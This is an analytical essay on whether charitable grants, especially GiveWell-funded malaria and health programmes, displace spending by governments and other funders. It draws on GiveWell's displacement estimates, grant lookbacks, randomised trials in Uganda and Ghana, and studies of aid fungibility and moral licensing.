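GiveWell guessed in 2018 that the money governments spent on a charity's program would otherwise have done about 75% as much good as money given to GiveDirectly. Compared with counting all costs equally, the new method doubled the estimated cost-effectiveness of the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats intestinal parasites, because governments and drug companies bore about 60% of its costs. The Against Malaria Foundation's estimate fell by a fifth because other funders might have paid for some of its nets.

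### The chance that another funder steps in

A simple formula covers the case where someone else might have paid for the whole programme. Let *p* be the chance that another funder would have stepped in, and let *v* be the value of what that funder does with the money instead, as a fraction of the programme's value. If nobody would have stepped in, your grant adds the whole programme. If somebody would have, your grant adds only their alternative. On average, the fraction of the programme's value that your grant adds is:

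(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × *v* = 1 − *p*(1 − *v*)

GiveWell's 2024 blog post *The fungibility question* gives figures for a programme that supplies young children with malaria medicine during the rainy season. The two most likely replacement funders were the Global Fund and the President's Malaria Initiative, a US government programme. GiveWell thought the Global Fund's alternative spending was about 14% as valuable as the medicine, so *v* is 0.14.

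| Place | Chance that another funder steps in | Fraction of value left | GiveWell's final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoto, Nigeria | 20% | 1 − 0.20 × 0.86 ≈ 0.83 | about 30 times cash |
| Togo | 65% | 1 − 0.65 × 0.86 ≈ 0.44 | about 11 times cash |

Displacement explains only part of the difference between 30 and 11. If Togo had Sokoto's 20% chance of displacement, its estimate would rise from 11 to about 21. The rest of the difference has to come from things like the malaria death rate and the cost of reaching each child.

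The value of *v* is also a guess, though some evidence supports it. A GiveWell employee told a reader that the Global Fund's displaced money does about 4.5 times as much good as cash, based on how the Global Fund had reallocated unused money in the past. The estimate for Gavi, which funds vaccines, was about twice as much good as cash. So GiveWell assumes that displaced money still does some good but loses most of its value.

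### Where the probabilities come from

Another reader, Angelo Tomedi, asked whether GiveWell had evidence for figures like 20% and 65% or was pulling them "out of a hat". The employee replied that the figures were "necessarily subjective guesses". GiveWell's researchers talk to government officials, other funders and experts, look at trends in malaria funding, and settle on a best guess because they have to decide on the grant.

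GiveWell publishes ranges for its displacement estimates. For malaria medicine in Burkina Faso, its best guess was that displacement lowered the value of a grant by 43%, with a range from 23% to 64%, which puts the final estimate between 11 and 24 times cash. For nets in Uganda, the best guess was 32%, with a range from 14% to 58%, or 10 to 20 times cash. Each displacement range covers only the middle half of what GiveWell thinks possible, so GiveWell considers the true figure as likely to fall outside the range as inside it. Even the low ends of the final estimates are well above the current minimum of 6 times cash. Uncertainty about other funders therefore affects the estimate of how much good these grants do more than it affects whether GiveWell should make them.

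A bias that affected every guess would be more worrying than a wide range. In late 2023, about five GiveWell researchers at a time spent two weeks on each Top Charity looking for flaws, in an exercise called red teaming. In *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024), GiveWell acknowledges that people may exaggerate the need when they talk to a funder. For example, a health official who hopes for a grant has little reason to say that the Global Fund would probably pay otherwise.

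The red team also worried that a ministry might leave nets out of its next budget or Global Fund application if it learns that GiveWell usually pays for them. GiveWell partly accounted for this in its estimates for nets and malaria medicine in Nigeria, but not in those for vitamin A or vaccination payments. Economists have tried to measure such effects in government budgets, but GiveWell had relied on judgement.

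GiveWell's grants may also bring in money that it doesn't count. It paid for the first malaria-medicine campaigns in Uganda. The government then expanded them across the Karamoja region and asked the Global Fund to pay for them in four of the nine districts. If the Global Fund's money would otherwise have gone to something less useful, GiveWell's original grant did more good than its model shows.

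By December 2025, GiveWell rated its progress on understanding other funders at 5 out of 10. It had postponed most of the work to deal with cuts in American aid. Red teaming as a whole led GiveWell to make about $37 million in grants it wouldn't otherwise have made and to stop about $20 million, out of roughly $340 million, but these changes were mainly due to better data on disease.

### Why had nobody else paid?

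Justin Sandefur, an economist at the Center for Global Development, a think tank, accepts in *The life (only) you can save* (2024) that about $4,500 given to the Against Malaria Foundation saves a life. He proposes studying why, if saving lives is that cheap, governments and aid agencies haven't already paid for the bed nets.

A funding gap can have several explanations, with different implications for donors. Other funders may be about to pay, in which case a donation mostly displaces their money. They may be short of money or bound by their own rules, in which case the gap is real. Or health ministries may think other programmes would do more good. The gap would then be real too, but donors would be overriding the priorities of the country they want to help, which is close to what Lechterman fears.

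In May 2024, GiveWell gave the Center for Global Development, a think tank, $197,000 to study why other funders don't fund certain programs. According to GiveWell's *Center for Global Development — Research on why other funders don't fund* (2024), the researchers would mainly interview health officials, aid agencies and large foundations. GiveWell recognized that paying for a study of its own assumptions could bias the result, and that officials might not speak frankly. It expected a report by February 2025. The report does not appear to have been published, and GiveWell's December 2025 progress summary mentions commissioning the study but gives no findings.

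GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* explains that the Global Fund gives no country more than 10% of its malaria money. A written rule like this is better evidence of a funding gap than an official's word. But the Democratic Republic of the Congo has about 11% of the world's malaria deaths, so dividing the money in proportion to deaths would give it only slightly more than the cap allows. The overall shortage of money probably matters at least as much as the cap.

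GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029* (2026) describes what would have happened without the grant. The Against Malaria Foundation expected the DRC to have about $137 million from the Global Fund and the American government, enough to protect 55 million people. That would have left 74 million people, in 16 of the 26 provinces, without nets from a mass campaign, though some of those provinces might have held smaller campaigns or given out nets through clinics.

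GiveWell will supply about two-thirds of the money for this round of campaigns, up from 36% in the previous round, when the Global Fund supplied 49%. GiveWell admits that other funders could respond to such a large grant by spending less on malaria in the country, now or in later rounds. The estimate of 46 million additional nets allows for what the Global Fund would have done in this round, but it can't account for what the Global Fund will do in 2030 if it has come to expect GiveWell to pay.

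### What happened to gaps left open

The most direct test is to see what happens when a charity considers a programme and then doesn't fund it. GiveWell did this in 2016 in *Would other organizations have funded AMF’s bednet distributions if AMF hadn’t?*, which covers five net distributions that the Against Malaria Foundation considered in 2012 and 2013 but didn't fund. In two places, people waited for nets from someone else, about 18 months in one and 36 in the other. In two more, another funder supplied the nets six to nine months later than the foundation would have. In the fifth, another funder committed the money soon after the foundation's talks fell through.

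GiveWell concluded that the foundation was not mainly displacing other money. When a reader, Rob Bensinger, asked what the cases would have looked like if it had been, GiveWell answered that other funders would have filled the gaps fairly quickly. But other funders did fill the gaps within nine months in three of the five cases.

GiveWell assumed that a net lasts 27 months on average. If we count the longest wait as 27 months, because the foundation's nets would have worn out by then, and the shortest as zero, the average wait is 12 months. By this rough calculation, the foundation's money would have added a bit less than half the protection that its nets provided, plus whatever the other funders did with the money they saved. That is close to GiveWell's 2018 guess that a typical extra net distribution had a 40% chance of going unfunded without the foundation.

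The sample has only five cases, which may not be typical. If the foundation dropped a distribution because of some local problem, the same problem may have put off other funders. In that case, ordinary distributions would find another funder faster than these did. GiveWell said in 2024 that it planned to check more recent near misses, but most of the work it postponed was of this kind.

The American aid freeze of 2025 threatened that year's malaria-medicine campaigns in six African countries, including Togo. GiveWell's *Short-Term SMC Campaign Gaps in Guinea, Mali, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Togo* reports that the organization provided about $3.2 million in April for preparations such as planning and training. In its model, GiveWell assumed that the campaigns would not happen without its support. The year before, it had estimated a 65% chance that another funder would pay for the medicine in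 Togo if it didn't.

American funding then resumed in time for the campaigns everywhere except Cameroon. If GiveWell had paid for all six campaigns outright, it would probably have displaced a good deal of American money. Instead it paid only for the preparations, mostly kept the organisations that the Americans had been using, and required them to return anything they hadn't spent if American funding resumed during the preparations. It also guaranteed the cost of the campaigns themselves in some countries in case American funding didn't resume.

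This shows that a funder who is unsure whether someone else will pay can reduce displacement by offering a grant that pays out only if nobody else does. It doesn't mean that the Americans would have rescued five of the six campaigns anyway, since the preparations may have made it possible for them to resume.

### What lookbacks can and can't show

GiveWell has recently begun to publish lookbacks, which compare what a past grant achieved with what GiveWell predicted. The results vary widely:

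| Grant | Prediction | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New Incentives, payments for vaccinating infants in Nigeria ($17 million) | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 |
| Helen Keller Intl, vitamin A in Nigeria ($5.5 million spent in the first two years) | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 |
| Evidence Action, chlorine dispensers for drinking water (about $65 million) | about half of people using them | about a sixth |
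| Against Malaria Foundation, nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (2023) | about a 25% fall in child deaths | about as predicted |

New Incentives did better mainly because it spent about $20 per child enrolled instead of $40. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* attributes this to economies of scale, greater efficiency and the fall in Nigeria's currency. GiveWell corrected that lookback within two weeks of publishing it, after finding an error that had roughly halved its estimate of the deaths averted by all its funding for the charity.

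The vitamin A result bears directly on claim 5 because it came in part from an error about what would have happened anyway. The estimated benefit fell by about four-fifths, partly because fewer Nigerian children lacked vitamin A than GiveWell had thought, and partly because more of them would have received capsules without the campaigns.

GiveWell overestimated how many people would use the chlorine dispensers. In GiveWell's June 2026 webinar, *Looking Back to Give Better*, staff explained that a separate study in Kenya had found much less chlorine in people's water than the charity's own monitoring had. Independent surveys confirmed the problem, and GiveWell did not renew the grant.

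For the nets, GiveWell compared children born just after a campaign in their province with children born just before it. The webinar reported a fall in child deaths of about a quarter. GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* reports a smaller fall of 16%. The death rate was 1.3 percentage points lower among children born in the year after a campaign, with a margin of error from a 2.8-point fall to a 0.3-point rise. This result is consistent with GiveWell's model, which implied a fall of up to about 14% for these children, but it is too imprecise to confirm the model on its own.

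This comparison tests whether net campaigns save lives, regardless of who pays for them. If the Global Fund would otherwise have paid for the same campaign in the same month, the children would have been just as well protected without GiveWell's grant, and the grant would have added only what the Global Fund did with the money it saved. A lookback can therefore confirm every prediction about a programme without showing whether the grant displaced other funding.

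A fifth lookback did try to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Between 2016 and 2022, GiveWell gave $13 million to Results for Development, a charity that helped Tanzania's government supply the antibiotic amoxicillin to treat children with pneumonia. The share of health facilities with the drug in stock rose from about 48% to 90%. GiveWell checked several medicines that the charity hadn't worked on and found that their supply had also risen, but more slowly.

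That is some evidence that the charity made a difference. However, the government had asked for help with amoxicillin because it already wanted to supply more, so it might have favoured that drug anyway. Tanzanian officials gave better evidence when they described how the charity had rebuilt their model for predicting demand. The old model had led them to order too little. Many reforms that critics want would need the same kind of investigation, because a government that agrees to a reform may already have been moving towards it.

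### Giving alongside a much larger donor

Small donors to GiveWell's charities must also consider what Good Ventures will do. If it promised to fill whatever funding gap they left, their gifts would only save it money, which is the hidden zero problem. They would have nothing to fund if it filled every gap first. For part of the 2010s, Good Ventures deliberately filled only some of the gap and left the rest to other donors.

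Ben Hoffman, a critic of GiveWell, thought this behaviour undermined the case for giving. In his 2019 post *Drowning Children Are Rare*, he recalls Singer's early suggestion that the price of a CD or a shirt could save a life, and notes that GiveWell by then put the cost at a few thousand dollars. Even that seemed too low to him. He argued that either foundations with billions were letting people die by holding back money that could save a life for every few thousand dollars, or such cheap opportunities were much scarcer than appeals to ordinary donors implied.

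The events of 2026 count against the idea that such opportunities are rare. GiveWell's $276 million grant works out at about $4,100 for each death averted, after allowing for what the Global Fund would have done. Reid cites an estimate of 610,000 malaria deaths worldwide in 2024. Preventing all of them at that price would cost $2.5 billion a year, though the price would rise well before the last death was prevented. A foundation could still spend a very large sum at roughly $4,100 per death averted.

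Hoffman was right that the cost of averting a death depends on how much the large funders spend, as the fall in GiveWell's minimum cost-effectiveness shows. A programme with the same mix of benefits as the Ituri grant that only just met the current minimum would cost about $10,000 per death averted, compared with $3,800 for Ituri. The $10,000 figure is a better guide than GiveWell's average to what an extra donation does, though GiveWell may well find a more cost-effective use for the donation than its minimum requires.

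A donor also needs to know whether Coefficient Giving will give less because others give more. It may not within a single year, since it has already announced how much it will give, but over several years it probably will to some extent. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that GiveWell's other donors gave $307 million in 2024, well below the $421 million GiveWell had projected. The shortfall was a minor reason Coefficient thought GiveWell's next opportunities were worth funding. If those donors had given the extra $114 million, Coefficient would have had slightly less reason to contribute.

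Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) puts the minimum cost-effectiveness for Coefficient's own global health and wellbeing grants at about 4.5 times cash in GiveWell's units. GiveWell's minimum is 6 times cash, so *v* in the displacement formula is about 4.5 ÷ 6, or 0.75. Even if every dollar you gave to GiveWell led Coefficient to move a dollar to its own grants, your gift would keep about three-quarters of its value.

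The 4.5 is uncertain because the two organisations disagree about Coefficient's riskier grants for research and policy. When both estimated a sample of these in 2025, Coefficient's figures were about three times GiveWell's. Coefficient now divides its figures by 1.6 as a compromise. Dividing by 3, in line with GiveWell's view, would lower the 4.5 to about 2.4 and *v* to 0.4. The disagreement is partly about the value of systemic work, but it affects even donors who only want to buy nets, because some of the money they displace could fund a policy campaign.

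Coefficient's plans show how hard it is to predict what another funder will do. In December 2025 it committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026. In July it raised that to $1 billion and called the increase "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state". By the end of November it had promised even more for each of the next two years. Coefficient had warned that its plans depended on volatile assets, but if a funder this close to GiveWell can't predict its own giving a year ahead, GiveWell should put very wide ranges on its guesses about the Global Fund.

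Some of Coefficient's new money will go through the Global Fund. Reid describes a partnership called the Malaria Impact Accelerator, which will support only malaria programmes that meet GiveWell's minimum, in a smaller number of badly affected countries. Earmarked money could still displace other funding, because the Global Fund could move some of its ordinary malaria money to other countries. But GiveWell will be working with the Global Fund, whose plans it has had to guess, and could ask it to commit to maintaining existing spending.

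Small donors can still add something. In *GiveWell Just Announced the Biggest Grant in Its History*, Jack Lewars pointed out in August that the $276 million covers three years in one country and doesn't mean the Against Malaria Foundation is "full". The grant mainly changes when the foundation will spend new donations. GiveWell now advises donors to choose its All Grants Fund because it needs flexibility as it grows. That advice also makes sense given displacement, since a flexible fund can move to another programme when a large donor fills a gap.

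### Pledges that people might have kept anyway

Giving What We Can has to make the same kind of subtraction for its members' donations. Someone who earns $60,000 and pledges a tenth of it gives $6,000 a year. If they would have given $2,000 without the pledge, it adds only $4,000. The organisation estimates this partly by asking members what they would otherwise have given, and discounts their donations accordingly. Members can only guess at the answer, and those who are grateful to the organisation may give it too much credit.

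A few very rich members could also outweigh everyone else. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the pledge as a student, and that other people now coming into wealth have given through GiveWell for years. If Amodei gives away a large fortune, Giving What We Can's impact could depend more on whether he would have done so without the pledge than on the answers of thousands of other members.

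## Randomised experiments on governments, citizens and donors

GiveWell's displacement estimates deal with money, but a charity can also take workers and patients from a public service.

Clough's essay on effective altruism's "political blind spot" is about charities that work alongside a state service. Imagine a district with a poor public clinic, where a charity opens a better one. Her argument would run roughly like this:

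1. Patients who can reach the charity's clinic stop using the public one.
2. Some of the public clinic's nurses leave too, because the charity pays more.
3. Officials come under less pressure to fix the public clinic, since many of the people who used to complain have gone.
4. The public clinic gets worse, and the people who still depend on it end up worse off than before the charity came.

A randomised trial could miss this harm. If researchers compared the charity's patients with people who still used the public clinic, the clinic's decline would even make the charity look more effective. Clough therefore wants evaluators to use a wider range of evidence, and wants donors to support groups that hold governments to account.

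A trial's findings can depend heavily on whom researchers survey. In *Effective altruism's blind spot*, Koch and Klop recount that the World Bank's first evaluation of a cash programme in the Philippines looked at children whose parents received the money, and reported a large fall in stunting. Other World Bank researchers later looked at families who received nothing, and found that stunting among their children had risen by 34%. The rise was greatest in remote villages where many families received cash, because food there had become more expensive. This harm came through markets, not the state, but a trial that surveys only recipients can miss a failing clinic in the same way. Researchers can catch many such losses by randomly assigning whole villages and surveying a sample of all the households in each.

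### When a charity hires the government's health worker

*The Unintended Consequences of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Services in Uganda* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian, 2020) used a design of this kind to test whether charities take staff from the state. Around 2009 the Ugandan government tried to recruit volunteer health workers in every village. The volunteers visited homes with young children or pregnant women, gave advice and free medicine, and handed out nets during national malaria campaigns. In June 2010 a large international charity started a similar service in 66 of 127 villages, which one of the researchers had picked at random. The charity's workers also sold soap, cooking oil and other goods on commission, and earned about $19 a month, while the government's volunteers earned nothing.

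When the charity arrived, 73 of the villages had a government worker. The other 54 had none because the government had failed to find or keep one. Deserranno and colleagues compared villages with and without the charity in each group, so both comparisons rest on the random draw. The table gives their results from December 2012, two and a half years after the charity arrived.

| Villages at the start | Change in government workers per village | Change in all health workers per village | Households that got care from any health worker in the past year |
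|---|---|---|---|
| With a government worker | −0.47 | +0.49 | fell from 59% to 45% |
| Without one | no clear change | +0.87 | rose from 20% to 51% |

Where the government already had a health worker, it lost about one for every two villages the charity entered. Those villages still ended up with more health workers on average, yet fewer households got any care. A likely reason is that the charity's workers spent little time on free health services. They worked about 13 hours a week, but a survey of the charity's staff across Uganda suggests that they spent only three to five of those hours on free services. Government volunteers in similar districts worked about ten hours a week.

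In roughly half of the villages that already had a government worker, the charity hired that same person. In the others it hired someone new, so the village then had two workers. This split was not random. The charity hired the government's worker more often in small villages, which probably had fewer people able to do the job. Deserranno and colleagues adjusted for village size, wealth, nearby clinics and other differences, but they still call this part of their analysis descriptive. Their estimates imply the following rates of infant death, per 1,000 births:

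| Health workers in the village | Adjusted for area only | Adjusted for other differences too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 117 |
| Charity's worker only, no government worker at the start | 73 | 33 |
| Government worker only | 49 | 39 |
| Charity hired the government worker | 101 | 103 |
| Charity hired a second worker | 17 | 0 |

On these figures, a village whose government worker moved to the charity was about as dangerous for infants as a village with no health worker. But the zero in the last row is implausible, because two part-time health workers could not prevent every infant death in a poor village. The estimates are also unstable. In villages that started with no worker, the charity appears to prevent 29 deaths per 1,000 births before the full adjustment and 84 after it. Adjustments should not usually change a randomised comparison that much, and the most likely explanation is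 that 54 villages are too few to measure something as rare as infant death.

The estimated harm from hiring the government's worker is steadier, at 52 or 64 extra deaths per 1,000 births. Neither estimate is quite statistically significant at the usual level, although the effect on the share of households that lost an infant is. The estimated harm also comes from fewer than 20 villages. The findings about workers and care are much firmer. The published study, *The Impact of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Capacity* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian, 2025), puts them first and calls the overall effects "nuanced".

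The charity may have hired teachers as well. In villages without a government health worker, the share of households reporting that the local school had opened at all in the past week fell from 89% to 84%, and attendance fell by about a tenth. But the researchers had no data on teachers' jobs, and without the full adjustment, the fall in openings could easily be due to chance.

Across all 127 villages, the charity had no clear effect on infant deaths or on how many households got care. The trial is good evidence for one part of claim 3, that a charity can take staff from a government and leave people with less care. It also shows a charity filling a gap that the government had tried and failed to fill. Refusing to hire government workers would not always solve the problem, because sometimes nobody else applies. In a similar recruitment drive elsewhere in Uganda, 29% of the government workers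 who applied to the charity were the only applicants for the job.

### A similar programme that cut child deaths

*Reducing Child Mortality in the Last Mile* (Björkman Nyqvist, Guariso and colleagues, 2019) reported much better results from nearly the same model. Two charities, Living Goods and BRAC, recruited women to visit homes, advise parents and sell health products in 115 randomly chosen Ugandan villages, while 99 other villages did not get the programme. Over three years the researchers counted 183 deaths in a sample of 6,192 children under five in the charities' villages, and 206 among 5,371 in the other villages. After allowing for how long each child had been at risk, they estimated that the programme cut deaths under five by 27%. Each death averted cost about $4,000, close to GiveWell's figure for nets in Ituri.

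The two trials appear to be distinct tests of the same model, probably with one charity in common. Deserranno and colleagues do not name their charity, but their description of it fits BRAC. Their trial had 66 villages with the programme and 61 without, whereas BRAC's part of the larger trial had 53 of each. Their trial ran from mid-2010 to December 2012, while the larger one began in January 2011 and had its final survey in late 2013. Deserranno and colleagues also compare their results with Björkman Nyqvist's as those of a separate study.

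Deserranno and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the charities displaced less government care in the larger trial. They calculate that the charities' arrival reduced the share of households that got care from a government worker by 3 percentage points in that trial, compared with 19 in their own. This would make sense if fewer of the villages in the larger trial had a government worker at the start, but nobody can check because Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues did not record which villages did.

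The 27% is a net figure. If a village lost its government volunteer to one of the charities, the researchers counted any child deaths that followed. Over three years, then, the programme's benefits to the children it was meant for outweighed whatever public care they lost. Clough's argument could still hold for later years or for people elsewhere. For example, if the charities had hired a nurse away from a district hospital that served both groups of villages, both groups would have suffered and comparing them would not have revealed the harm.

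### When officials move money elsewhere

A government can also respond to a charity by spending its own money elsewhere. Kate Baldwin, Dean Karlan and colleagues tested for this in Ghana (*Participatory Development and Institutional Crowd Out*, 2019). The charity in their experiment encouraged villagers to help plan and run local development projects. According to Deserranno and colleagues' summary, the government moved resources away from the places that received the charity's programme, and outcomes there got worse.

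*The charity trap*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, describes what appears to be the same experiment. Money moved away from government institutions that villagers had relied on. A broad measure of the villagers' well-being, covering food, health, education and income, fell by 0.1 standard deviations, enough to move a household from the middle to about the 46th percentile. One theory in the post is that the charity led people to spend their time on local authorities with little power, when higher-level politics would have helped them more.

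This is the closest match to Clough's fear, since officials' response to the charity left people worse off. But the comparison may exaggerate the total harm. Suppose officials move $100 from a village with the project to one without it. The first village loses $100 and the second gains $100, so researchers see a $200 gap even though total public spending hasn't changed. The result also depended on the charity's project doing too little to make up for the lost money. If it had worked well, officials might have been right to send their money where people had less help.

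Uganda's government could not have responded this way to the health charity because it kept no central record of which villages had a health worker. Ministries usually know far more about bed nets because they help plan the campaigns. In this respect, the Ghanaian result is more relevant to nets.

### Whether citizens ask less of the state

In Clough's third step, citizens put less pressure on the state. Springman (2022), in *The Political Economy of NGO Service Provision*, tested this with surveys of Ugandans some years after a charity had brought health services to randomly chosen villages. The government was running a similar programme everywhere, so people had a public service to complain about or defend. The charity's programme was probably the one that Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues evaluated, since Springman cites both their trial and Living Goods.

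People with access to the charity's services became more likely to prefer charities to the government as providers, but they were no less engaged in politics and saw the government as no less legitimate. They also gave more credit to the president. Springman concludes that people saw charities as a resource that powerful politicians control, and rewarded the politicians they thought had sent it. *Off The Hook?* (2020), a dissertation on charities and domestic politics, makes the same argument about incumbents in general.

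These villagers had the time and opportunity to lose interest in the state, but their engagement did not fall, which counts against Clough's account. But a president who gets credit for a charity's work might lose less support for neglecting public clinics. Voters would still take part but would reward the wrong people, which would weaken accountability in a different way from the one she describes. The new preference for charities could also matter later, if people start asking a charity for a clinic instead of their member of parliament.

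In *Does Development Aid Undermine Political Accountability?* (2015), Raymond Guiteras and Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak studied leaders and voters in Bangladesh. A large sanitation programme offered latrine subsidies to randomly chosen communities. Local leaders responded by spending more time in those communities, and residents gave them credit for the programme even though it had been assigned by chance. When a public lottery decided which households got a subsidy, the winners gave politicians no more credit than the losers did.

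When the researchers later told some households that the money had come from outside and that chance had decided who got it, the extra credit disappeared. The problem Springman found may therefore have a simple remedy, at least where a charity is free to say who paid. The remedy may be harder to apply to a national net campaign, because the health ministry usually helps to run it and deserves some of the credit.

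### From village health workers to nets, capsules and vaccination payments

None of these experiments tested a programme that GiveWell recommends. The charity in Deserranno's study put a permanent worker in each village to do nearly the same job as the government's volunteer. A bed-net campaign happens every few years and needs many people for a short time. In Uganda the government's volunteers handed out the nets, so the campaigns relied on public workers rather than replacing them.

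Koch and Klop nevertheless think net programmes can draw staff away from public health care. They argue that large, well-funded programmes for a single disease pay better, so doctors, nurses and managers leave routine services to work on them. Deserranno and colleagues cite figures from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where a financial assistant earned $87 a month from the government and $583 from an American charity. The risk from nets is therefore probably greater in the offices that run the malaria programme than in the villages, and neither Ugandan trial could have detected it in those offices.

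Campaigns also use public workers' time. Koch and Klop cite GiveWell's estimate that Uganda's government contributes about $47,000 in kind for every $1 million spent on nets. That is a small share of the cost, but the staff may be hard to replace.

GiveWell's figures for the Ituri grant imply roughly 2,500 deaths averted among 400,000 children, so damage to public health care would cancel the benefit of the nets if it caused one extra death for every 160 children reached. About 120,000 babies would be born to a population of that size while the nets lasted. In Deserranno's worst case, where every village lost its health worker and infant deaths rose by 64 per 1,000 births, about 7,700 more infants would die. The same damage in a third of the villages would therefore cancel the benefit. There is no evidence that net campaigns do this, and the figure of 64 is shaky, but the calculation shows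 that an evaluator should check whether a programme takes health workers from villages, even if it rarely happens.

Vitamin A campaigns, like net campaigns, need many workers for a few days at a time. If nurses leave their clinics to give out capsules, patients may have to wait or go home. If the campaign pays volunteers who would otherwise have been farming, public health care loses nothing. We cannot tell from the trials which is more common.

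Vaccination payments reverse Clough's first step by bringing patients to the state's own service. Parents receive the money for taking their babies to a clinic, which in Nigeria is usually public. The payments could still overload that service, or leave parents less willing to come once the payments stop, but neither Deserranno nor Springman studied these effects.

GiveWell seems to agree that the risk varies. Koch and Klop quote it as saying that whether charities crowd out state programmes is an important question, but not "especially pertinent" to GiveDirectly compared with some other programmes GiveWell recommends. They complain that GiveWell acknowledges the question without pursuing it. This criticism is fair for the effects on staff and political pressure, but less fair for the effects on money, which GiveWell does try to estimate.

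Working with a government avoids some of these problems, but it won't necessarily improve the government. In *The Inadequacy of Resources Without Reform*, Clough (2018) studied a five-year partnership between an education charity and the state government of Punjab, in India, and found that the charity's technical help had narrow effects that varied over time. This was a case study, not an experiment, so it can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that a charity can cooperate fully with a ministry without fixing its failings.

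### Whether giving makes donors less political

Gomberg's charge of quietism concerns donors in rich countries, who may feel they have done their part after paying for bed nets. The best-known relevant experiments come from climate policy research.

In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein ran six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Some participants considered only a carbon tax. Others also considered a policy of enrolling households in green energy unless they opted out, and this group supported the tax less. The researchers attribute this to false hope that the easy policy would solve the problem cheaply. The effect disappeared when they told participants how little that policy would achieve.

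Participants in the experiment chose between policies and did not perform a private act, though the result is often taken as evidence that small private acts weaken support for reform. It applies to the debate over charity only if donors also see nets as a substitute for reform. Donors who think that $6 saves a life might see them that way, but those who have read that it takes several thousand dollars, and that malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year, have less reason to hope that nets can replace reform.

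Seth Werfel came closer to testing the charge in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), using survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan. He asked a random group to report what they had done to save energy after the Fukushima nuclear disaster, which made them less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions. The effect was larger among those who had done more. These people were thinking about their own good deeds, as a donor might, but Werfel only reminded them of what they had already done and measured their answers a few minutes later. The results may not hold for a donor's politics over the following year.

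Psychologists use the term moral licensing for the broader idea that people who have done something good feel freer to behave badly afterwards. Irene Blanken and colleagues combined 91 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (2015) and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. An effect of that size would lower support for a policy from 50% to about 38%.

That average is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish a small study if it finds something striking. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for this in two ways in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (2019). One method lowered the effect to 0.18, which would put support at about 43%. The other gave −0.05, close to zero and slightly in the opposite direction. The two methods make different assumptions about which studies go unpublished, so the literature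 doesn't settle whether moral licensing has a modest effect or none. Most of the studies also measured behaviour such as cheating or helping a stranger in a laboratory, which is very different from voting or lobbying.

A direct test would pay for a randomly chosen group of people to make a real donation to a bed-net charity, then offer everyone in the study the chance to write to a legislator about aid. Detecting a fall from 50% to 47% in the share who write would take more than 4,000 people in each group. The study would also need to follow people for months, because giving might instead draw them into a cause and make them more political.

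Some evidence comes from actual donations, although nobody randomised them. In *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, Pinar Yildirim, Andrei Simonov and colleagues (2020) used American records of gifts to the Red Cross and to political campaigns. People gave less to politics when a natural disaster abroad led them to give more to charity, and less to charity when political advertising led them to give more to politics. This supports part of Gomberg's charge, but it doesn't show that donors became less interested in politics, because they may have had a fixed amount to give.

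How much this matters depends on what the political money would have achieved. Donations to rival candidates partly cancel out, as Alexander pointed out, so moving $100 from an American election to disaster relief may hinder reform very little. It would hinder reform much more if the $100 would otherwise have gone to a promising campaign for a better health law.

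## Observational studies: does aid replace other spending or weaken governments?

Donors are unlikely to choose at random which countries receive health aid, so economists have to study how finance ministries respond to it by using budget records, which also reflect many other changes happening at the same time.

### What happens to health budgets

In the most influential study, *Public financing of health in developing countries*, Lu, Schneider and colleagues (2010) examined 111 countries from 1995 to 2006. They subtracted the health aid each government received from its total health spending and treated the rest as the government's own money. They then estimated how that amount changed with aid, allowing for national income, government size, HIV and debt relief.

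| Each extra $1 of health aid given to | Change in the government's own health spending | The same, after allowing for effects on later budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | −$0.43 to −$0.46 | −$1.01 to −$1.14 |
| Charities and other private bodies | +$0.58 to +$0.69 | +$1.36 to +$1.72 |

Each range comes from running the same analysis on two databases, one from the World Health Organization and one from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). If governments cut their own health spending by 43 cents for each dollar of aid they receive, donors have to give about $1.75 to raise total health spending by $1. If governments cut a dollar or more, aid doesn't raise total health spending.

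A cut in the health budget isn't necessarily a loss to the country, since the finance ministry may have spent the money on schools or clean water, though it may also have spent it on the army. Lu and colleagues tried to trace the money in Zambia and Malawi and found that people there were unsure where it had gone.

The underlying data are poor. More than a third of the World Health Organization's figures were missing, including 44% of those for low-income countries, so Lu and colleagues filled the gaps with statistical estimates. Where both databases had data, the figures often differed. Of $19 billion in health aid in 2006, Lu and colleagues could trace only $5.7 billion to the countries they studied.

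Subtracting aid from total spending can also make aid appear to displace government spending when it didn't. Suppose a government spends $100 million of its own money on health and receives $20 million in health aid. Its accounts should show $120 million. If they leave out the aid and show $100 million, a researcher who subtracts $20 million will wrongly conclude that the government spent only $80 million of its own money, cutting a dollar for every dollar of aid.

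The economist Nicolas Van de Sijpe made a related point about aid that never passes through a government's budget. Dieleman, Graves and Hanlon, in *The fungibility of health aid*, accepted that the distinction between this aid and on-budget aid matters. They added 23 countries and four years of data, used two methods meant to address the problem, and still found substantial displacement.

### A retraction and a better objection

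In May 2012, Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid published a reanalysis that attributed the result to a few unusual countries and questionable data. They withdrew it the next month. They explained in *Retraction* (Batniji and Bendavid, 2012) that they had meant to compare each country with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between countries such as Malawi and Brazil, but their published table had left out that step. When they included it, their estimate was about as large as the original study's.

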